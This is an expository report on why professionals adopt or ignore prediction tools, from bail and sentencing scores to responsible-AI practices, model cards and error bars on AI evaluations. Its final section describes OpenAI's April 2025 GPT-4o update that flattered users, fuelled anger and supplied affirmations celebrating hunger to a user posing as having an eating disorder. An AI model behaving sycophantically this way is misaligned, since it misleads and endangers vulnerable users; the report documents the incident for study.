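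The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and tests showed that the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that Abrams and colleagues could not measure its effect on sentencing. Random assignment does not help much when few people use what they receive. Suppose consulting a forecast shortened sentences by 10 percent, but lawyers did so in only one case in 20. Average sentences would be just 0.5 percent shorter in the cases where lawyers had access to forecasts. To detect an effect a twentieth as large, researchers need about 400 times as many cases.

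Abrams and colleagues used interviews, a prediction quiz and the results of the experiment to work out why the lawyers held back from using the tool. One reason was that attorneys were hard to persuade to adopt new technology, because they were used to their own ways of working and doubted that the software would help. Saying in advance that a tool sounds interesting takes little effort, whereas using this one meant logging in to a separate website. The emergency physicians in Pittsburgh had likewise passed up a worksheet that took them a minute or less.

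Some attorneys also distrusted an algorithm that lacked facts they had. A defender may know that a witness has changed their story, or that the client has started drug treatment, and Zhao lists neither among the inputs. Grove and Meehl had already answered this objection in general terms, since experts in their studies usually had more information than the rule and still did no better. Abrams and colleagues found the same distrust even where the algorithm was more accurate than the lawyers' intuition. But a defender could have used both, by starting from the forecast and adjusting it for the witness's changed story.

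The third obstacle was that designing the algorithm raised ethical questions, which could reduce lawyers' trust in it. One such question, which better data would not settle, is whether a defender should want the model to include race. If Black defendants in a county receive longer sentences than white defendants for the same offense, a model that includes race will predict more accurately, but lawyers who rely on it may advise Black clients to accept worse offers. Leaving race out will make those clients' prospects look better than they are, and they may turn down the best offer they will get.

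Some defense lawyers objected to the experiment itself. The Simple Justice blogger argued that no lawyer could ethically volunteer clients for a test of an unvalidated tool. When a reader suggested asking clients for informed consent, as in a clinical trial, he replied that a lawyer could not advise a client on how much to rely on a tool of unknown accuracy. Another reader worried that the software would mainly help lawyers persuade their own clients to take plea deals.

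The point about accuracy was fair in 2016, but researchers can check forecasts against closed cases without putting any client at risk. It is harder to learn whether accurate forecasts lead to better deals, because only lawyers who use them in live cases can find out. The defenders were declining a tool that had been validated for predicting sentences but not for improving them. That makes their reluctance easier to defend, but it also prevented anyone from learning whether the software helps clients get better deals.

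The experiment shows that access, accuracy and stated interest together were not enough to get these lawyers to use the tool. It is weaker evidence of how much each obstacle mattered, because the researchers did not vary the obstacles. A test could put the forecast directly into some lawyers' case files, for example, and leave others to log in. Other kinds of obstacles may matter too. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 public defense professionals across the United States about AI more generally and found barriers including cost, office norms and the need to keep client information confidential.

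### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

After an arrest, a judge decides on what terms the defendant can leave jail before trial, and often sets money bail, an amount the defendant must post to get out. Judges make these decisions in minutes. The law gives them a fairly narrow aim, which is to set the lowest bail that will protect the public and bring the defendant back to court.

A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which more than 40 counties use. It adds up points for nine risk factors, which its designers weighted using 750,000 observations.

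Kentucky's judges already had access to risk predictions before June 2011, when a new policy required judges to consider them and added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The state calculated risk the same way before and after, so Albright could isolate the effect of telling a decision-maker what to do with a prediction they already have, which most research on algorithms cannot do.

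She first compared defendants at low or moderate risk, for whom the recommendation was new, with those at high risk, for whom it did not change. After June 2011, lenient decisions (those not to set money bail) rose by 50 percent for the first group relative to the second. For example, a rate of 40 lenient decisions per 100 cases would have risen to 60.

Defendants at low and high risk differ in many ways, so Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Judges might treat these two groups differently just because one is labeled "high risk", but that was already true before the policy. She therefore measured how much the gap between them grew. Suppose judges had been lenient with 30 percent of defendants just below the line and 25 percent of those just above it, and the first share then rose to 42 percent while the second stayed the same.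 The gap would have grown by 12 points, from five to 17, and 12 points is 40 percent of the original 30. Albright's actual estimate was also around 40 percent.

Part of that increase could have come from judges who had ignored the predictions until the policy required them to look. To estimate how often they had, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. She concluded that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

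She checked this with defendants who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a score to see that such a person is low risk, yet lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges.

### Blame as an incentive

Albright's explanation is that an official recommendation to release would shift some of the blame for a mistake from the judge to whoever designed the recommendation. Like a parole board, a judge can expect public blame when someone they release commits a crime, but rarely for jailing a harmless person.

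Suppose a judge counts the harm of setting money bail as 10, and the blame for misconduct by someone released without it as 50. The judge will not require money bail when the chance of misconduct is below 10/50, or 20 percent. If the recommendation reduces the blame to 30, the limit rises to 10/30, or about 33 percent. Defendants with a 25 percent risk now avoid money bail, although the judge's opinion of them has not changed.

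Albright's results show that algorithms affect judges in some way other than improving their forecasts. She says only that the results are consistent with the blame theory, and they do not measure blame directly. Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the people who wrote the policy, or because accepting a default saves time when each decision takes minutes. A better test would compare judges who face an election soon with judges who do not, since blame should matter more to the first group.

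Albright cites other evidence that recommendations themselves influence decisions. One study of sentencing guidelines found that when someone miscalculated the recommended sentence, the error changed the sentence the judge imposed. Release rates also fell by 50 percent after Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains immigrants, removed release recommendations from its algorithm. But the agency changed the algorithm's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

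Bail decisions could change a lot without greatly reducing the number of people in jail. Before Albright's study, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac examined risk assessment in Kentucky and Virginia in *Roadblock to Reform*, a 2018 report for the American Constitution Society. They found that some judges followed the recommendations most of the time and others only rarely, so reforms meant to reduce incarceration could have little or no effect. This is compatible with Albright's findings, because Albright measured whether judges set money bail, and some defendants who no longer had to pay would have paid and gone home anyway.

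Stevenson and Doleac's explanation also centers on blame. According to the summary in the society's announcement, *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018), both states select judges in a politicized way, which gives judges a reason to appear tough on crime. This may well explain why judges overall were less lenient than reformers had hoped. It explains less well why judges within a state differed so much, since they all faced the same selection system.

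Fear of blame can therefore lead judges to follow a tool or to ignore it. A recommendation to release protects a judge from blame only if the public accepts it as a good reason for the release. Where voters see the algorithm as a way to let dangerous people out, a cautious judge is safer ignoring it.

### How good judges' overrides are

Judges who override a risk score can usually defend the decision in two ways. They may think the score is wrong about this defendant, or they may accept the score but want to release more or fewer people than the policy does. Only the first defense is a claim to predict better than the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests that claim using bail decisions from a large mid-Atlantic city whose courts started using a pretrial risk score earlier than most.

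They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, and 18 percent of those released miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 700 people with the lowest risk scores. If only 15 percent of them would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's overrides have made the decisions less accurate. This measure does not penalize a judge for being stricter or more lenient than the policy, because the algorithm has to match that judge's release rate.

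Some of the algorithm's 700 stayed in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges, who saw similar defendants because cases reached them more or less at random. Suppose the misconduct rate among low-scoring defendants is 10 percent for judges who release 80 percent of them and 11 percent for judges who release 90 percent. Extending the line suggests 12 percent for a judge who releases them all, which is the figure needed to assess the algorithm. The method depends on extending the line correctly, but the researchers tried several ways and got similar results.

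On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent of the mean rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes were counted separately, so the judges were not just concentrating on the most serious kind of misconduct.

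The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that counts overrides, as the federal parole board did, could not have told the two groups apart. The judges' experience, politics and demographics did not distinguish the groups either. The one notable difference was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

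The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so whatever else they noticed was helping them. The other judges did worse than theirs, much like the clinicians whom Goldberg had imitated with equations. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on money bail, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race.

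Weaker judges also gave too much weight to some facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case involving another defendant's arrest for a serious violent offense while awaiting trial, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. Angelova and colleagues treat this reaction as a prediction error, in which a vivid case distorts a judge's sense of the odds. Fear of blame could produce the same behavior, because such a case also reminds a judge of what happens to the colleague who ordered the release.

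This study comes closer than the earlier comparisons to settling whether genuine "broken legs" make experts' overrides worthwhile, which Grove and Meehl left open in 1996. In this city, they did for about one judge in 10. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger than the evidence for its causes, which the researchers call suggestive. A court that banned overrides would prevent some judges from improving on the algorithm, but unlimited discretion leaves decisions mostly to judges who do not improve on it. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to consider the factors that their best colleagues use, but they did not test whether this works.

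### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Bail suits this kind of test because judges are legally required to consider little besides risk. Sentencing judges also have to decide how much punishment a person deserves, so overriding the tool may be a deliberate choice even if it predicts risk less accurately.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations, and there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. The pattern suggested that judges had aims other than preventing crime, most clearly in how they treated age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score, while judges often treat it as a reason for mercy. The researchers estimated that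 if judges had followed the algorithm, the largest change would have been a higher relative incarceration rate for defendants under 23.

A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may therefore have judged the risk correctly. Parole boards had similarly said that prediction answered only one of their questions. The scores were a validated way to estimate risk, but following them would have settled a dispute about punishment that the legislature had not openly addressed.

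Mercy for the young does not account for every departure from the scores. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used risk assessment and were divided in their opinions of it. If mercy were the only reason to depart, judges who shared that value should have departed at similar rates. A later sentencing study led by Yi-Jen Ho, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, found that following the recommendations reduced both incarceration and reoffending, and that judges' departures from them disadvantaged Black defendants.

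Ho's conclusion looks more favorable to the scores than Stevenson and Doleac's, but Ho examines what happens when judges follow a recommendation, while Stevenson and Doleac examine what happened when a state introduced the scores and left judges free to ignore them. A tool can do well by the first measure and still fail by the second. The effect of following a recommendation is also harder to measure, because judges may follow a lenient one mainly when other facts in the case already point to a good outcome.

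### Why judges ignore a score

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) is based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, where judges had largely ignored a new risk assessment tool for sentencing. Pruss traces this mainly to how the courts and the state's sentencing commission had handled the tool, rather than to algorithm aversion.

One cause was that the commission removed the risk scores after protests, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. That left judges with little more than advice on when to order a pre-sentence report, a background investigation of the defendant. But counties already had their own norms about when to order these reports, so the advice often either matched what judges would have done anyway or conflicted with their county's practice. Some judges also did not know the tool existed.

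By the time the prediction tool reached the courtroom, Pennsylvania's adoption of it was largely a formality. Judges who had never heard of the tool could not have been prejudiced against it, and those who found it useless after its main content was removed may have been right. More training in statistics would not have helped much, but telling judges about the tool would have been an easy first step. It is impossible to tell from the interviews how much each cause mattered, because the causes were all present at once and people do not always know why they ignore something.

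Some judges do use risk scores, but selectively. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts about their pretrial hearings. The judges worked under heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, and the law required them both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions. They tended to bring up scores when doing so helped justify a punitive decision. This is the opposite of what Kentucky's policy encouraged, but the motive may be similar, since a judge can also point to a high score if anyone objects. A court that tracked how often judges cited the scores would count all of these hearings as use of the tool, even those where the judge would have made the same order without it.

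## Staff who promote safety practices inside technology companies

In technology companies, employees who want colleagues to follow a safety practice usually have less authority than the people they need to persuade. Most technology companies began serious work on what they call "responsible AI" around 2018. The term covers efforts to make AI systems fair, private, transparent and safe.

Most of the practices these employees promote have been endorsed but not validated. Fairness testing, for example, checks whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups than others. It can reveal a fault in a product, but researchers have rarely measured whether companies that routinely test for fairness cause less harm.

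### Interviews from 2019 and 2022

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in the United States. The researchers found them through contacts and referrals, and chose people whose work directly affected AI products. Fourteen worked alone rather than in a team. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and some of these volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews.

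The interviewees' employers mostly acted only when outsiders pushed them. Some interviewees therefore used the threat of bad publicity, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. One took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. A few companies had started to review products before anyone complained, but these reviews still usually depended on a determined employee.

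*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observing talks and webinars in 2022. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because they had signed nondisclosure agreements. Interviewees said colleagues were generally friendly, but launching products on time came first. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection would delay the launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back an ethics team that got in the way of a launch.

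Companies also rewarded teams for meeting targets such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had no comparable figures. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money if it left its platform unrestricted than if it restricted it, but he never saw any. The emergency physicians in Pittsburgh could not see the benefit of their formula either, though a hospital can at least count its admissions. A company can measure how long a review delays a launch, but it often cannot count the harm that the review prevented.

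Part of the problem was a lack of knowledge. When ethics staff recommended fairness tests, engineers reasonably asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. A lender can work out its cut-off for approving loans from what it earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. Neither the law nor research provided a similar way to calculate how equal a system's error rates should be.

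Ethics staff had no formal authority, so they relied on personal persuasion. One, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, found out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting results to it. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Frequent reorganizations undid this work by breaking up the relationships it depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Whether a company fixed a problem therefore depended heavily on who raised it and whom they knew.

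Raising a problem could also be risky. Dave left a company where he would have had to report, without protection, any serious issue that came up close to a launch. Ethics staff who recommended a delay had nothing like the official recommendation that may have shielded Kentucky judges from some of the blame for releasing a defendant.

These accounts come mostly from people who believed in the work. Product managers might have replied that some recommendations were too vague to justify a delay, but the one director whom Ali and colleagues quote at length offers no support for that argument. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

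### What later studies found

The work has since become more professional. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, employees often discovered bias by accident or tested for it on their own initiative. Studies since 2023 describe specialized jobs, standard testing procedures and, for some employees, performance targets for documentation. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

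Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than building and launching products. That count combines all years, so it doesn't show whether the problem has eased, but studies from 2024 and 2025 still describe unrealistic deadlines. The evidence is mostly what practitioners told researchers, and only two studies included controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field from the inside but are also assessing their employer's industry.

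Some of the new adoption is superficial. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. Others worried that their own reviews were turning into box-ticking.

More than 100 of the studies found that tools and guidelines were too general for the products teams were building, but better tools may not be enough. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers who set out in 2023 to improve one organization's templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on 11 meetings and four working sessions, they concluded that the more pressing problem was that staff resisted these tools or saw no connection to their own work. The two problems are related, because a data scientist who receives an unsuitable checklist has some reason to think the whole exercise does not apply.

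Managers may also resist a test because it exposes problems. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China about red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to learn how it could cause harm. Some worked at technology companies, and others worked at universities, at testing firms or on government projects. Eleven said that red teaming started only after developers had built the software, when a basic flaw would be expensive to fix. One tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team found that it could pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system, and leaders ordered the team to stop the attacks.

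A manager who doubts that a fairness checklist reduces harm may be right, since hardly anyone has measured whether it does. But a successful attack during a test is direct evidence of a fault in the product, and stopping the test leaves the fault in place. Stopping the test is therefore harder to defend than a parole board's refusal to rely on a table that might be out of date.

### Departures and disputes at the leading developers

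Most of these studies concern fairness or harmful content at a wide range of companies, so they may not describe people who work on catastrophic risks at the leading AI developers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 2025 interviews that included research scientists at those developers, but it is mainly about whether AI will take over AI research.

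News reports suggest that safety staff at AI companies also face reorganizations and personal risk. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026. OpenAI's head of safety left in July while the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

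In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety and said the firings would make other safety workers afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to the last claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

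These reports show that people left, but the reasons are disputed, and outsiders cannot tell from the reports whether any safety practice fell out of use. Reporters are also more likely to hear about an employee who resigns in protest than about one who quietly gets a practice adopted. The merger may have brought safety staff into projects earlier, as Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted, or it may have left them reporting to someone whose main job is to produce better models.

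### Model cards

One practice that responsible-AI staff promote is publishing model cards, which researchers can count because they are public. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 that developers publish a model card with each model, a short standard document that describes its intended uses, training and test data, results and limits. They also asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a face-recognition model is right about 97 percent of 900 lighter-skinned people and 77 percent of 100 darker-skinned people. Its overall accuracy is 95 percent, and a buyer who sees only that figure will not know that the model is wrong about nearly a quarter of the darker-skinned people.

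In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models that developers had shared on the website Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43 percent, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. Measured by downloads, developers had largely adopted model cards. The table shows how many of the cards had each section filled in.

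| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they had made the model but not how well it worked or where it failed. Only 26.9 percent of the completed evaluation sections discussed results, or about 4 percent of all cards by this count. Liang and colleagues' keyword-searching software may have missed information under unusual headings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between training and evaluation sections. The gap was also growing, because the share of cards with a training section was rising while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling.

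Effort explains some of the pattern. Model-building software automatically wrote about 85 percent of the environmental sections. But a Hugging Face employee wrote model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes each. Writing a card is this quick only if someone has already tested the model. A developer with no results for different groups would need much longer to produce them.

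In an experiment that gave 42 models new model cards, weekly downloads rose by 29 percent for 16 of the models. The other 26 did no better than similar models without new cards, perhaps because the follow-up period included Thanksgiving. Even a consistent rise would show only that cards attract users. The experiment did not test whether users who read a card avoid harmful mistakes, so model cards are still endorsed but not validated.

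### What large developers disclose

Hugging Face hosts models from thousands of contributors, so its model cards reveal little about the biggest companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 major developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, such as training data sources and computing power used. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

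The drop probably overstates the change in companies' behavior, because the researchers revised the list of questions and added several companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Rankings are a fairer guide than averages, since all the companies faced the same questions in a given year. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

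Companies published test results more readily than the details outsiders would need to check them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions has the same kind of advantage that Burgess's parole table had in his own test.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from an excellent one. This is a guess about motives, but an engineer at a Chinese e-commerce platform described much the same policy to Ren and colleagues. He said the company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety, so it aimed to be "the second least" to escape regulators' attention.

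### How methods reach rival companies

Safety methods spread most visibly through published research. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use those predictions to train the first model. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post that appears to date from 2025, points out that researchers intended the method to make AI safer but that it also made chatbots commercially successful. Rival companies therefore had a business reason to copy it, as lenders had with credit scoring.

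People also take methods from one company to another, though this leaves less of a record. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and presumably brought some of its methods with them. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", but this is one person's impression.

Companies can also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they set up in 2023. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. From what is public, the agreement does not seem to cover remedies, so a company might learn about a danger from a rival without learning how the rival deals with it. It is also unclear how binding the agreement is.

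Companies keep some safety research to themselves. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research on existential risks. Both may be right, because French-Owen was also describing work on everyday problems such as abuse and self-harm. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported pushback against publishing research that drew attention to existential risks. Researchers at Anthropic described more freedom to publish, but said teams weighed the benefit of a paper against the time it took.

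Google DeepMind has tightened its rules on publishing research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) also found some evidence that AI developers published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. Those figures cover AI research in general, so they do not show that the company withheld safety findings.

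Companies' motives for withholding safety methods are more speculative. The blog post suggests that a company might withhold a method to market itself as the only safe supplier, to get ahead of future regulation, or to avoid criticism for not using the method because it costs too much. There is little evidence of this at AI developers. The best support comes from a 2025 study of self-driving cars, in which employees said that safety data gave their companies a competitive edge. The post says that most safety work probably goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time. Secrecy is sometimes right, since publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers. But a company cannot adopt a method that its rivals have kept secret, so slow spread between companies does not always mean that a company chose not to use the method.

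### Who has to change course

Psychologists, physicians and judges made their own predictions, and a formula threatened to replace part of the judgment that gave them their standing. At an AI developer, the person who has to change course is usually a product or research lead. A bad test result can delay a launch or cause the team to miss a target, but it does not threaten that person's professional skill in the same way. Algorithm aversion and professional pride therefore probably explain less of the resistance at AI developers than they did in hospitals.

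Lending is a closer parallel, because executives chose the credit scorecard and loan officers had little say. But Fair Isaac could promise those executives fewer defaults or more loans. Safety staff usually ask for time and money now for a benefit they cannot measure.

Safety staff want to use the tests but often lack the authority to act on the results, whereas physicians had the authority to use a formula and often did not want to. On one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior testers faced a defending team of 17 senior engineers, and more training for the testers would not have changed who made the decisions.

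A lead who launches a product despite a bad test result is overriding the test, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in 2025. Federal parole examiners had to explain their overrides in writing. By contrast, Rakova and colleagues found in interviews that it was often unclear who was responsible for handling an ethical objection. Participants in the researchers' workshop proposed giving a veto to people at several levels, from individual employees to the board. The idea addresses the right problem, but the workshop did not test it, and a veto would be of little use to employees who feared losing their jobs for using it.

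Deng and colleagues report that leaders are more willing to pay for this work when customers ask for it or the law requires it. Yet even in finance, hiring and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, the studies they reviewed found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

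## Testing AI models before release

Developers can improve AI testing by reporting each test score with error bars, which show the range where the true score probably lies. Calculating them takes only a formula from an introductory statistics course.

### Error bars on a test score

Suppose a developer gives two models the same 200 questions. Model A answers 160 correctly (80 percent) and model B answers 168 (84 percent). B may not be the better model, because these questions are only a sample of those the developer could have asked, and another 200 would have produced somewhat different scores.

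The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to the next. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For A, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points, and for B it is 2.6 points. Error bars usually extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction, because a range built this way contains the true score about 95 percent of the time. A's range is 74.5 to 85.5 percent, and B's is 78.9 to 89.1 percent.

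The developer squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 3.8 points for the gap between the models. B leads by four points, with a 95 percent margin of error of 7.5 points. Two equally good models would produce a gap of four points or more about 30 percent of the time.

The developer can narrow the range by comparing the models question by question. Suppose both models get 150 questions right and 22 wrong, A alone gets 10 right, and B alone gets 18. Only the 28 questions where they differ help determine which is better, and if the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur about 18 percent of the time. B could still be anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 9.2 points better, so 200 questions are too few to tell whether the models differ. With this much disagreement between the models, the developer would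 need about 680 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of four points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied textbook statistical formulas to AI evaluations. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, wrote that the industry usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. He recommended publishing standard errors, comparing models question by question, and calculating in advance how many questions a test needs. He also warned that related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the one calculated as if the questions were unrelated.

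A developer that has already run a test can calculate error bars for the results in seconds, so the extra work is a poor reason to leave them out.

### How often researchers use them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0 percent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly all of them were published too early for Miller's paper to have influenced them, and the review left out tests that developers kept in-house.

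Nobody has repeated the count on newer benchmarks, but smaller studies suggest that the omission is still common. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reports of results in studies of AI hiring tools gave no measure of variability. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' safety reports from spring 2025. All three had used a version of the same test of practical virology knowledge, but only Google DeepMind's report gave labeled confidence intervals for it. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, cautions that its evaluations are "subject to some variation", but readers need to know how much they vary.

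Developers often omit other basic details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, outsiders supplied 16.6 percent of these settings and developers supplied none.

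Without error bars, people can easily mistake luck for progress. The model at the top of a ranking is likely to have been lucky as well as good. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues also validated a statistical correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winners' scores from 2.38 points to 0.73.

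Leaving error bars off safety test results can affect a decision to launch. If a new model scores 80 percent on a safety test and the old one scored 84, the new model may be less safe, or the developer may have drawn an unlucky set of questions. People can call the drop noise or a warning depending on whether they want to launch. Error bars do not settle that disagreement, but they show whether the developer needs to test the models on more questions before deciding.

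### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter and agree with users too much. AI researchers call this sycophancy. The model endorsed people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

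OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared on April 29, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail three days later. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies as a training signal. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

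Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those with the update seemed to like it. Staff who specialized in model behavior had spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Some said it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

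OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Managers therefore had to weigh good scores and happy users against a few people's impressions, and they launched the update. OpenAI later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

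In this case, OpenAI trusted its figures over its testers' sound doubts because nobody had measured flattery. This does not contradict Meehl's finding, because in his comparisons the rule and the expert predicted the same outcome. OpenAI's figures measured whether users liked the model, while the testers had noticed something else about it. The user trial was a particularly poor check because flattery tends to raise approval. OpenAI had also used approval in training, so the good ratings in the trial were partly caused by the flattery itself.

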